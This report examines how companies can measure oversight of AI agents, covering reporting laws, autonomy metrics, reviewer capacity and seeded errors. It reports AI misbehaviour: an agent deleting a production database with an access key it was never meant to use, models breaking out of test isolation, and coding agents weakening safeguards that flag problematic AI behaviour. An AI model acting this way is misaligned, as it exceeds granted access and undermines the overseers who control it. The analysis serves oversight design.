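The NTSB usually takes one to two years to investigate a major accident. AI companies replace their models much faster. The January break-in involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Eight or nine months later, on 2 October, when Anthropic (2026) published a summary of another new model, three newer versions of Opus had already come out (4.7, 5 and 5.5). At that pace, an investigation as long as the Southwest one would end six or seven versions later.

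An incident is less useful to study when it is discovered late. By September, Anthropic had studied the January incident less thoroughly than the others, partly because it had found the incident so recently and partly because the model was old and had gone through different training. If Anthropic had found the incident in February, it would have been investigating its current model.

But lessons from an older model can still apply to newer ones. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real situations, but the problem evidently persisted in the newer models. Lessons about a model's surroundings last even longer. For example, a rule that testers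 must verify the isolation of a test environment remains just as useful when the next model arrives.

A company that deploys agents should therefore investigate its own controls at least as carefully as the model. The insurer's supplier may replace the model before the insurer has understood one of the model's mistakes, but the ten engineers and their 400 hours will still be there.

### What companies must report, and how soon

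Aviation law requires US airlines to notify the NTSB of an accident immediately. The closest equivalents for AI are newer and narrower.

Under Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, must actively collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires the same providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, breaches obligations that protect fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment.

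California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These are mainly catastrophic harms; injuries or deaths from a loss of control or from stolen models; and cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape oversight in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

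| Law | Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident in general | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
| California SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

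SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The EU's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties in Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, so in practice they are postponed too. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. In the United States, the White House has also mandated that AI companies report security incidents, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

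The deadlines in the table start when a company learns of an incident. If Anthropic had found the January break-in on 15 August, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 30 August, at least seven months after the event. Such a rule limits how long a company can delay reporting an incident after noticing it, but not how long it takes to notice. Article 72 comes closer to addressing detection because it requires companies to look for problems, though it sets no time limit for finding them.

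Many events that would be useful to learn from also fall outside these laws. Anthropic's break-ins apparently injured nobody, and the company found no attempt to evade its oversight, so SB 53 probably did not require it to report them. Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 generally requires companies to report near misses. Article 73 probably would not cover the insurer's agent, because the Act treats AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not an agent that maintains claims software.

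SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, much as aviation protects pilots who report their own mistakes. The aviation system, however, also encourages pilots to report small errors that caused no harm.

### What public incident databases can show

Several organisations publish collections of AI incidents. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which started in 2020 and relies largely on press reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. These collections are useful for learning what can go wrong. For example, a company about to give an agent access to its payment system can look up what happened to others that did so.

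Postmortems can't show how often things go wrong, because they contain only what somebody noticed and made public. A search in June 2026 would have turned up none of Anthropic's break-ins, because no one knew about them. Postmortems also depend on what journalists find interesting. A false murder tip makes the news, while a wrong figure in a supplier's invoice usually doesn't.

The databases also lack a count of total use, so they can't show whether incidents per use are rising or falling. Stanford University's AI Index, drawing on the AI Incident Database, reported 233 incidents in 2024, about 56% more than the year before. Assuming reporting habits stayed the same, incidents per use fell by 22% if AI use doubled in 2024, since $1.56/2 = 0.78$, but rose by 30% if use grew by only 20%.

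Even when the total number of runs is known, a failure rate is useful only if that total counts the relevant runs. Anthropic's July review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in separate tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas Anthropic's total included every run in which a model might have obtained it. The two reviews also covered different models and tasks, and neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour for Claude.

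A company can do better with its own records because it can count both what its agents do and what goes wrong, as the insurer can with its 12,000 changes.

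## Measuring autonomy, speed and complexity

The insurer can't work out how much checking its AI creates until it knows which agents it has, what each can do, and how often they do it.

### Listing agents, permissions and consequential actions

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes that financial institutions automatically compile a list of their AI agents. Software scans the configuration files that define each agent and records the underlying model, the instructions, the tools the agent can use and the other agents it depends on. The scan runs on a schedule and whenever somebody changes a file. If an agent depends on an unlisted system, a person must investigate before the agent may run.

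Such a scan finds only what teams have declared. An engineer may install a coding agent on a laptop without telling anyone, and that agent may come across access keys that nobody meant to give it. The insurer should therefore also start from the keys to its claims database, payment system and cloud provider, and find out what each one permits and which agents could read it.

Most of what agents do is harmless, so the next step is to pick out the actions that could cause harm. Narayanan and Nagaraj sort tools into those that read internal data, those that read external data, those that make reversible changes, and those that make irreversible changes, such as wire transfers. The insurer might select four actions from the last two classes: releasing a software change, altering a payment rule, deleting claims records and writing to a customer.

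Each measure should be calculated separately for each type of action, because routine actions can hide changes in the rest. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, of which 9,900 only read data, without approval, and 100 change payment rules. If engineers approve all 100 changes in one month and none in the next, the share of actions taken without approval rises from 99% to 100% overall, but from zero to 100% for changes to payment rules.

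### Autonomy

The most direct measure of autonomy is the share of consequential actions an agent carries out without a person's prior approval. Several researchers have proposed scales instead. In the *Recursive Governance* scale, a person approves every action at level 1. At level 2 the agent goes ahead unless someone intervenes in time, and at level 3 someone reviews a summary of its actions once a day. At level 4 a person sees only exceptions, and at level 5 nobody reviews individual actions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has a similar scale, from "hands on" to "mind off", for the autonomy a company chooses to allow.

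A scale is quick to apply and forces a company to decide who is responsible for what. Its weakness is that it records the rule and not the practice. Narayanan and Nagaraj feed their autonomy level $A$ into a risk score, together with the potential harm $I$ (from 1 to 10) and a score $T$ for the agent's tools (at most 20):

$$R = 0.6 \times I \times A + 0.4 \times T$$

An agent that scores below 15.2 falls into the lowest of three risk tiers and needs only basic tests of its output before release. A trading agent with the highest possible harm and tool scores still falls into this tier if a person must approve every trade, because its autonomy level is then recorded as 1 and its score is $0.6 \times 10 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 20 = 14$. If the person approves every trade without reading it, the agent is really at level 5 and should score 38, the maximum. The system was tested only on a simulated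 inventory of 17 agents, where the recorded levels were correct by construction.

The insurer has the same problem. Its agent was at level 1 in both January and December because an engineer approved every change. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore calls for evidence that approvals are real, including how long people spend on each one and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

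Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines behaviour rather than rules, using sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and about a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. It measured, among other things, how long each stretch of Claude Code's work lasted before the agent finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The median was around 45 seconds and barely changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. At that rate, a company with 20,000 stretches of agent work a month would have about 20 that long, which the median would not reveal.

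Duration can also mislead when the technology changes. A model that works twice as fast does the same unsupervised work in half the time, and several agents working in parallel shorten the time further. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026), a scheme for scoring what companies get out of AI, counts both the steps an agent takes without intervention and the hours it actively runs. The insurer would benefit from recording both.

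Anthropic also found that new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its working stretches compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but not every interruption is a form of oversight. In 17% of cases, people interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others because they wanted to take the next step themselves.

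Customers' agents appeared to have less human supervision on harder tasks, with people involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But the figures also leave out reviews that customers carried out later in their own systems, which Anthropic couldn't see.

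Records of behaviour are also incomplete, because they can't show a dangerous permission that an agent has never used. A company therefore needs both the scale and the logs to track what it allows agents to do and what happens in practice.

Reversibility should be measured alongside autonomy because it determines how much a missing approval matters. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action and how hard it is to undo in practice, not on who authorised it. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 50,000 actions a month would take 400 irreversible ones. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes measuring the share of supposedly reversible actions that people can reverse within a stated time. The insurer could test this by undoing a sample of changes in a copy of its claims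 system.

### Tasks completed without help

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. These tests don't measure oversight, but they can give a company advance warning, because people tend to hand over more work once an agent can finish it alone.

OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures published in November:

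| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that the rise may not come entirely from greater ability, because researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A company that gave agents the same freedom on every task based on an average would be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others.

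Even at 46%, more than half of the shorter tasks fail or need help, and somebody has to tell the failures from the successes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one intervention. Each intervention also gave a person a reason to look at the work, and those incidental checks disappear as agents need less help.

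### Speed

The number of consequential actions a day is the easier part of speed to measure. In May 2026, Anthropic merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day into its code (Anthropic, 2026). By September it was merging over 30,000 a day. Spread evenly around the clock, that is an increase from one change every 35 seconds to about one every three.

The size of the increase depends on which days one compares. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), a post on Willison's programming blog, reproduces a chart of daily merges that shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The peak is twelve times May's average, and the early September level is seven times that average. Anthropic also replaced its code review system over the summer, so the chart counts pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) in spring and the new system's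 "change requests" in autumn. If agents now submit the same work in smaller pieces, part of the rise does not reflect additional work. Even so, most companies could not come close to matching a sevenfold rise in about four months by hiring reviewers.

Counting lines of code avoids the problem of smaller pieces, but the lines themselves may become worse or less concise. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) calculates what an eightfold rise in code merged per day at Anthropic implies for its research. He has to assume that each line is as good and as concise as before. A third option is to measure how long agents run. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as long. Any company with session logs can calculate this ratio, although an hour of running may produce a large change or nothing at all.

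The harder part is comparing the time between an action and its irreversible effect with the time a person needs to intervene. At PocketOS, a small company, the effect came before a person could intervene on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It decided to solve this by deleting a storage volume, and found an access key in an unrelated file. Staff had created the key to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete production data. In nine seconds and with a single command, the agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it.

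Crane alerted the chief executive of Railway, the cloud provider, within ten minutes. That was a fast response, but ten minutes is more than 60 times as long as the deletion took. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest.

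Railway eventually recovered the data. Abdelwahab, who gives the provider's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that PocketOS has all of it back. The deletion was reversible, but not in time for a Saturday morning's bookings, so a measure of reversibility needs a time limit.

Abdelwahab also explains that there was no time to intervene because a deletion command sent directly to Railway's systems took effect at once, whereas customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both, so there is now time to stop a deletion even though agents are as fast as before. Companies can often gain more by delaying the irreversible step than by slowing the agent.

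To measure how quickly staff respond, a company can run a drill in which an agent does something forbidden but harmless, and time how long staff take to notice, understand and stop it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends also counting the actions the agent takes during the delay. An agent that acts every 20 seconds would take 30 more actions during a ten-minute response.

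For actions that people must approve beforehand, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) divides the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the result is below 1, nobody can approve each action properly, so the company must either let the system act without approval or not automate that action. A company may face this choice when it uses an agent to block cyberattacks. PocketOS did not face it, because the deletion could have waited all weekend for approval.

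### Complexity

The number of lines or files in a change is easy to count but a poor guide to its difficulty. An engineer may need a minute for 5,000 lines generated by a standard tool and an hour for one altered line in a payment rule. The number of systems that a change affects is more informative.

It is hard to tell from a final output which agents contributed to it. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulated bank, one of the least risky agents formats reports. It uses the output of an agent that sends alerts, which relies on one that monitors position limits, which relies on one that executes trades. A wrong figure in a report could therefore come from any of the four. A company can use its inventory to count the agents upstream of each output, if teams have declared the links between them.

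The most useful measure of complexity is how many minutes a competent reviewer needs, because it can be compared directly with the hours available. The minutes reviewers actually spend are a poor substitute. *Toward a Science of Intent* includes a measure of human seconds per authorised action. At the insurer, this fell from 3,600 in January to 900 in December, which a manager could mistake for efficiency.

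The insurer can estimate how many minutes a review needs by timing a sample. Someone outside the review team sorts the month's changes into a few classes and draws 20 at random from each. Experienced engineers then review each change with no time limit, stopping when they can explain what it does, what it could break and how to reverse it. They record the minutes they spend actively reviewing, including any time reading related code. Measuring whether they also find the faults is a separate task.

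Suppose December's 1,600 changes give these results:

| Class of change | Share of changes | Average minutes needed | Contribution to overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and settings | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| Code within one system | 30% | 35 | 10.5 |
| Code affecting several systems | 10% | 135 | 13.5 |

The average change needs 30 minutes of review, twice the time the engineers have. Changes that affect several systems are a tenth of the total but take up 45% of the review time. If their share doubled to 20% and the share of wording changes fell by the same amount, the average would rise to 42.5 minutes even if the total number of changes stayed the same.

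Twenty changes per class are enough for a usable estimate. If $w$ is the share of each class, $s$ the standard deviation of its review times and $n$ the number timed, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\sum \frac{w^2 s^2}{n}}$$

With standard deviations of 5, 20 and 70 minutes, the standard error is about 2.2 minutes, so the true average probably lies between 26 and 34 minutes. The exercise takes 60 hours, but most of that is not extra work, because these changes needed a proper review anyway.

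The insurer must use the mean, not the median. Most changes are small, so the median might be about 13 minutes, which would put December's reading at under 350 hours instead of 800. The insurer should also repeat the exercise every few months and whenever the supplier replaces the model, since a new model may write clearer or more tangled code.

### Counting errors and incentives

Many of the people who supply these numbers have a stake in them. For each measure, the table lists a source, a mistake that is easy to make and a likely cause of distortion.

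| Measure | Data source | Common counting error | Who could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions without prior approval | Action and approval logs | Treating approval of a plan as approval of every step | Engineers who approve in bulk |
| Length of uninterrupted work | Session logs | Restarting the clock when one agent hands over to another | Teams whose agents ask trivial questions |
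| Reversibility | Timed test reversals | Assuming that a backup works because it exists | System owners who test only easy cases |
| Actions per day | Logs of the systems that agents change | Crediting an agent's actions to the employee whose account it uses | Teams that split or bundle changes |
| Time to irreversible effect | Tests on dummy data | Timing only one of several routes to the same action | Suppliers who advertise an undo period with exceptions |
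| Time to intervene | Unannounced drills | Starting the clock at the alert instead of the action | Managers who warn staff of a drill |
| Size and systems affected | Code and dependency records | Counting files that standard tools generate | Engineers who split a risky change into parts |
| Agents in a chain | Inventory and logs of calls between agents | Counting only declared links | Teams that leave links undeclared |
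| Minutes a reviewer needs | Timed sample | Leaving out changes that reviewers gave up on | Reviewers who want more colleagues, or managers who want fewer |

Agents can distort the data too. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. The insurer should therefore take its counts from logs that its agents have no permission to change.

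## Measuring how much reviewers can check

The insurer's 1,600 changes in December needed 800 hours of review, but its ten engineers had only 400 hours for it. Together they work about 1,600 hours a month, and they spend the rest writing code, sitting in meetings and fixing things that break. Headcount alone would not show this shortfall, because 800 hours is only half of their total working time.

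*Review capacity* is the hours of proper checking that the available reviewers can do in a given period, and it is usually far less than the hours they are paid for. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent three months assessing Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by scheming. Each gave it about a day a week, so the review took about four person-months rather than the eighteen that six full-time reviewers would have provided.

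The insurer can't gain much by asking its engineers to review all day. Its 400 hours already amount to two hours per engineer per working day, and *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites a general rule in code inspection of stopping after two hours. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an article on a tool vendor's research, advises against reviewing more than 200 to 400 lines at once, because the number of defects found per line dropped sharply above 200. American airport officers watch X-ray images for at most 30 minutes at a time. These limits are partly custom. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) proposed experiments to find the best session length for airport officers, and write that the origin of the 30-minute limit is unclear.

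Not every engineer can review every change. In December, 160 changes affected several systems, and reviewing them at 135 minutes each required 360 hours. If only three of the ten engineers understand how claims, accounts and fraud detection interact, the insurer has 120 hours for that work. It should therefore measure review capacity separately for each class of change.

### Faster reading finds fewer faults

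The *detection rate* is the share of real faults in reviewed work that the reviewers find. It tends to fall when they read faster. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* summarises several studies of code inspection, including one by Russell from 1991 that gives results for three speeds. Multiplying the first two columns gives the third:

| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
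|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Inspectors found about six errors per hour at any reading speed, even though the fast ones covered five times as much code. If the insurer's engineers work the same way, they would find about as many faults by reading 800 changes carefully as by rushing through all 1,600, and they would know which 800 nobody had read.

The pattern is less clear in another study in the same summary, where errors found per line fell by 62% between 50 and 200 lines an hour, but the number found per hour varied more. People may also read simple code faster, and simple code has fewer errors to find. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) dealt with part of this problem by analysing two sets of programs (371 and 246) while controlling for the developers' ability and other differences, and reading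 speed still mattered. Developers who read at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code, although they were reviewing their own work.

Published detection rates vary widely. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes an IBM system in which formal inspections found 82% of all defects. At the organisation in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), colleagues reading a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%, and developers checking their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14%. Those are different activities, so speed explains only part of the gap. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents should replace human inspection, cites a Microsoft study's conclusion that reviews there do not find deep, logical bugs and are mainly good for spreading knowledge and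 keeping code maintainable. IBM's inspections were planned and had several stages, whereas a modern review is often one person reading a change on a screen.

Of the research on human limits, these studies come closest to the insurer's situation, because its engineers also read code. But the inspectors read code written by other people and could ask them what they had meant, while the insurer's engineers read code written by an agent. An agent may also use more lines for the same job, so a rule of 200 lines an hour doesn't transfer. It is safe to conclude that if the engineers halve their reading time, they will miss some of the faults they used to find, but the insurer has to measure how many.

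### People miss rare faults more often

As an AI model improves, its mistakes become rarer, and reviewers may miss a larger share of them. In a typical visual search experiment, participants look at a screen full of Ls and say whether there is a T among them. Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in a simulated baggage check quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

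Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe of experts who read mammograms. The experts missed 30% of the cancers in their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a session where it was common.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people remained about as able to tell a target from a harmless item, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. The average shift was large, about 1.8 standard deviations, and expertise made no significant difference. Small studies reported the biggest shifts, so the published average is probably too high. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*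 (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributed most of the misses in a 60-person experiment to wandering attention. If that is right, breaks should reduce the number of misses.

People are also more likely to miss a particular type of target when that type is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players looked for 78 banned items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, an engineer who corrects clumsy wording every day may miss a change that pays claims twice if such a change appears only once a year.

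None of these experiments involved reading code, which takes longer than glancing at a bag and depends more on understanding. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Code reviewers seldom get this feedback, so the effect on them may be weaker.

Even at full strength, the effect would not cancel out the benefit of a better agent. Suppose the agent's faults fall from ten per hundred changes to one, and the share that engineers miss rises from 12% to 30%, as in the mammogram study. The faults that get past the engineers then fall from 1.2 per hundred changes to 0.3. The insurer gets a fourfold reduction, but a manager who assumed the miss rate would stay at 12% would have expected a tenfold one.

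### Alarms and permission requests

Control-room operators in refineries and power stations have long received more alarms than they can handle. The best-known guide is *Alarm Systems* (2024), now in its fourth edition, from EEMUA, an association of industrial companies. An earlier edition recommended an average of 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, and no more than ten in any ten minutes, according to the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011). The international standard IEC 62682 has nearly the same limits, according to a comparison by IChemE (2021). The actual averages that *Alarm handling* lists for different industries range from 900 to 2,000 a day.

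Explosions at an Australian gas plant in 1998 killed two people. The plant's operators routinely ignored alarms, which came at a rate of 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the regulator HSE, advises companies to set alarms so that operators have time to respond before the situation gets worse. Even for a well-designed system, the usual assumption in HSE's *Control systems* is that an operator fails to act correctly one time in ten. With exceptional care, a company may be able to claim one in a hundred, but nothing better.

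A person supervising an AI agent often gets requests to approve the agent's next command, which are similar to alarms. An agent that asks once a minute makes ten requests in ten minutes, a rate the guide allows for alarms only as a peak. The comparison is loose, because an alarm is supposed to mean that something is wrong, whereas most permission requests are harmless and take seconds to answer. But it is still useful to count the signals each person gets and remove the useless ones. At one petrochemical plant, nine alarms caused 85% of all alarm activity. From a similar count, a company could learn which harmless commands to allow without asking.

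Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users of its coding agent stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier figure of 93%, which Anthropic may have measured differently.

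A 97% approval rate proves little by itself, because 97% of the requests may have been fine. Anthropic also tested people on commands it knew to be dangerous. The website Hyrax reports that they blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. The software classifier that decides which commands may run in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic makes the classifier and ran the test, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

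The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. Some rejections may reflect only a preference for a different approach. Still, a company would probably get better decisions by asking people fewer, larger questions, provided it does not treat approval of a plan as approval of every step.

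### Does overseeing agents erode the skills it needs?

So far, this section has treated reviewers' abilities as fixed and only their workload as changing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that their abilities decline too. It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, even though the operator must still take over in the hardest cases. People who hand work to AI agents likewise go from doing a task to approving it. They get less practice in judging evidence, lose track of what the agent is doing and accept its output more readily. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next round of approvals worse.

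Mitchell and colleagues made no new measurements for this position paper. They cite other researchers' studies that found loss of skill, weaker critical thinking and excessive trust among people who use AI. In one, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues infer the effects on long-term oversight of agents from these studies. The training loop, which they call "potential", is also an inference.

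The inference about skill is plausible but could be wrong. Someone who lets AI write an essay practises very little, but an engineer who reads code for two hours a day practises a large part of what review requires. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that following an agent through a long plan is harder than judging a search result, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to think oversight is hard, but showing that people get worse at it would take a study of the same reviewers over a year or more.

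A decline in reviewers' expertise would be harmful, however. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* cites earlier research in which reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found, while changes to the review process made almost no difference. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. The insurer could have each engineer write some changes without AI every month, and would lose a little output if the worry proves unfounded.

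### Signs of hurried review

Most companies already have records that can reveal hurried review. Each measure also has innocent explanations:

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Median review time for each class of change | Large changes take barely longer than small ones | Engineers read the code elsewhere before opening the review |
| Share of silent approvals | It rises among large changes | Engineers discuss the changes in person |
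| Share of requests approved | It stays near 100% as the work gets harder | The agent has improved |
| Share of proposals that people override | It falls during a long session | Riskier proposals come first |
| Share of working time spent supervising agents | It rises with no reduction in other duties | Engineers are still learning to use a new agent |

Averages over all changes can hide the worst shortages. Suppose December's fifteen minutes per change consist of 10 minutes for changes to wording and settings, 20 for code within one system and 30 for code affecting several systems. The wording changes then get all the time they need, while the changes that could do the most damage get less than a quarter of theirs. The median is the better summary within each class, because an engineer who opens a change on Friday and approves it on Monday appears to have read it for three days. (For working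 out how many hours the work needs, the insurer still has to use the mean.)

A *silent approval* is an approval without any written comment. It is often reasonable, since a correct spelling fix needs no comment. Silence on a change that affects several systems is more worrying, because a careful reader would usually have at least a question. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments at Anthropic rose from 16% to 54% as the company gained confidence in its automated reviewers, so at one time 84% had no substantive comment. The share of silent approvals stops being a useful measure once managers set a target for it and engineers start typing "looks good" to meet it.

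An override is a decision to reject or edit what the agent proposes. Time spent supervising agents is harder to record, because it includes checking the agent's work, writing instructions, answering its questions and repairing what it produces, and only the checking counts as review. The insurer could ask engineers at random moments what they are doing, which would burden them less than timesheets.

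Mitchell and colleagues, who propose several of these measures, warn that the measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may use them to judge individuals. Figures for whole teams reduce that risk, but they don't remove the ambiguity in the table. When overrides fall, either the agent has improved or the reviewers have stopped looking, and only a test with known faults can distinguish the two.

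### Seeded errors

*Seeded errors* are known faults that a company inserts into work to find out how many its reviewers catch. Airports in many countries do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fake. In the United States, officers whose monthly score drops below a set standard must retrain.

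The insurer could run a similar test every quarter. Someone outside the review team picks 30 of the agent's changes and adds a fault to each, modelled on real faults such as October's double payments. The changes then go through the normal queue. Engineers know these tests happen but not which changes have added faults. The release software blocks these 30 changes so that a missed fault can't reach a customer. After each review, the tester tells the engineer about the fault and restores the original change.

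Suppose the engineers find 21 of the 30, a detection rate of 70%. The true rate may be quite different, because 30 is a small sample. The lower end of the 95% interval is the rate $p$ at which they would find 21 or more only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=21}^{30}\binom{30}{k}p^k(1-p)^{30-k}=0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.51$$

The same calculation for 21 or fewer gives an upper end of about 85%. If the engineers find 17 errors next quarter, the drop could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the interval to about ten points on either side would require about 80 seeded errors.

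*Review coverage* is the share of AI output that receives any review. If the engineers review 60% of changes and find 70% of the faults in them, they catch

$$0.60 \times 0.70 = 0.42$$

or 42% of all faults. Allowing for the small sample, the figure is between about 30% and 51%. This assumes that faults are equally common in the changes nobody reads. If the engineers pick the riskiest changes, and these contain 80% of the faults, they catch 56%.

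Seeding errors can distort what it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a rare T among Ls. They found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra trials with a known target and revealed it afterwards. Later experiments suggested that the extra trials made targets seem more common, and that the benefit depended on how closely the known targets resembled the real ones. At the insurer, adding 30 seeded errors in a month with 16 real ones would nearly triple the total, which might make the engineers more alert than usual. Spreading the seeded errors over a quarter's 4,800 changes reduces the problem.

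Extra alertness would be welcome, but a company shouldn't rely on seeding test cases to produce it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read every scan.

### Automated reviewers

Software can also review an agent's work, without getting tired. At Anthropic, several AI agents with narrow assignments review each pull request, and people concentrate on regulated or critical code. Clinton describes several checks on these reviewing agents. A new agent starts in "shadow mode", in which a person must approve its comments. Staff also try to get malicious changes past it, and people examine a sample of the automated approvals.

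An automated reviewer adds capacity, but its detection rate can't simply be combined with the engineers', because both may miss the same errors. Suppose the insurer installs one and it finds 18 of the 30 seeded errors, or 60%. The engineers missed nine. If the software's mistakes were unrelated to theirs, it should find about 60% of those nine, and together they would catch about 88% of all the errors. But if the faults that are hard for people are also hard for software, it might find only two of the nine, and together they would catch 23 of 30, or 77%.

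The software is worth much more on changes that people don't read. With the engineers covering 60% of changes and the software covering all of them, the share of faults caught is

$$0.60 \times 0.77 + 0.40 \times 0.60 \approx 0.70$$

compared with 42% for the engineers alone. Of the 28 points gained, 24 come from changes that nobody else looks at.

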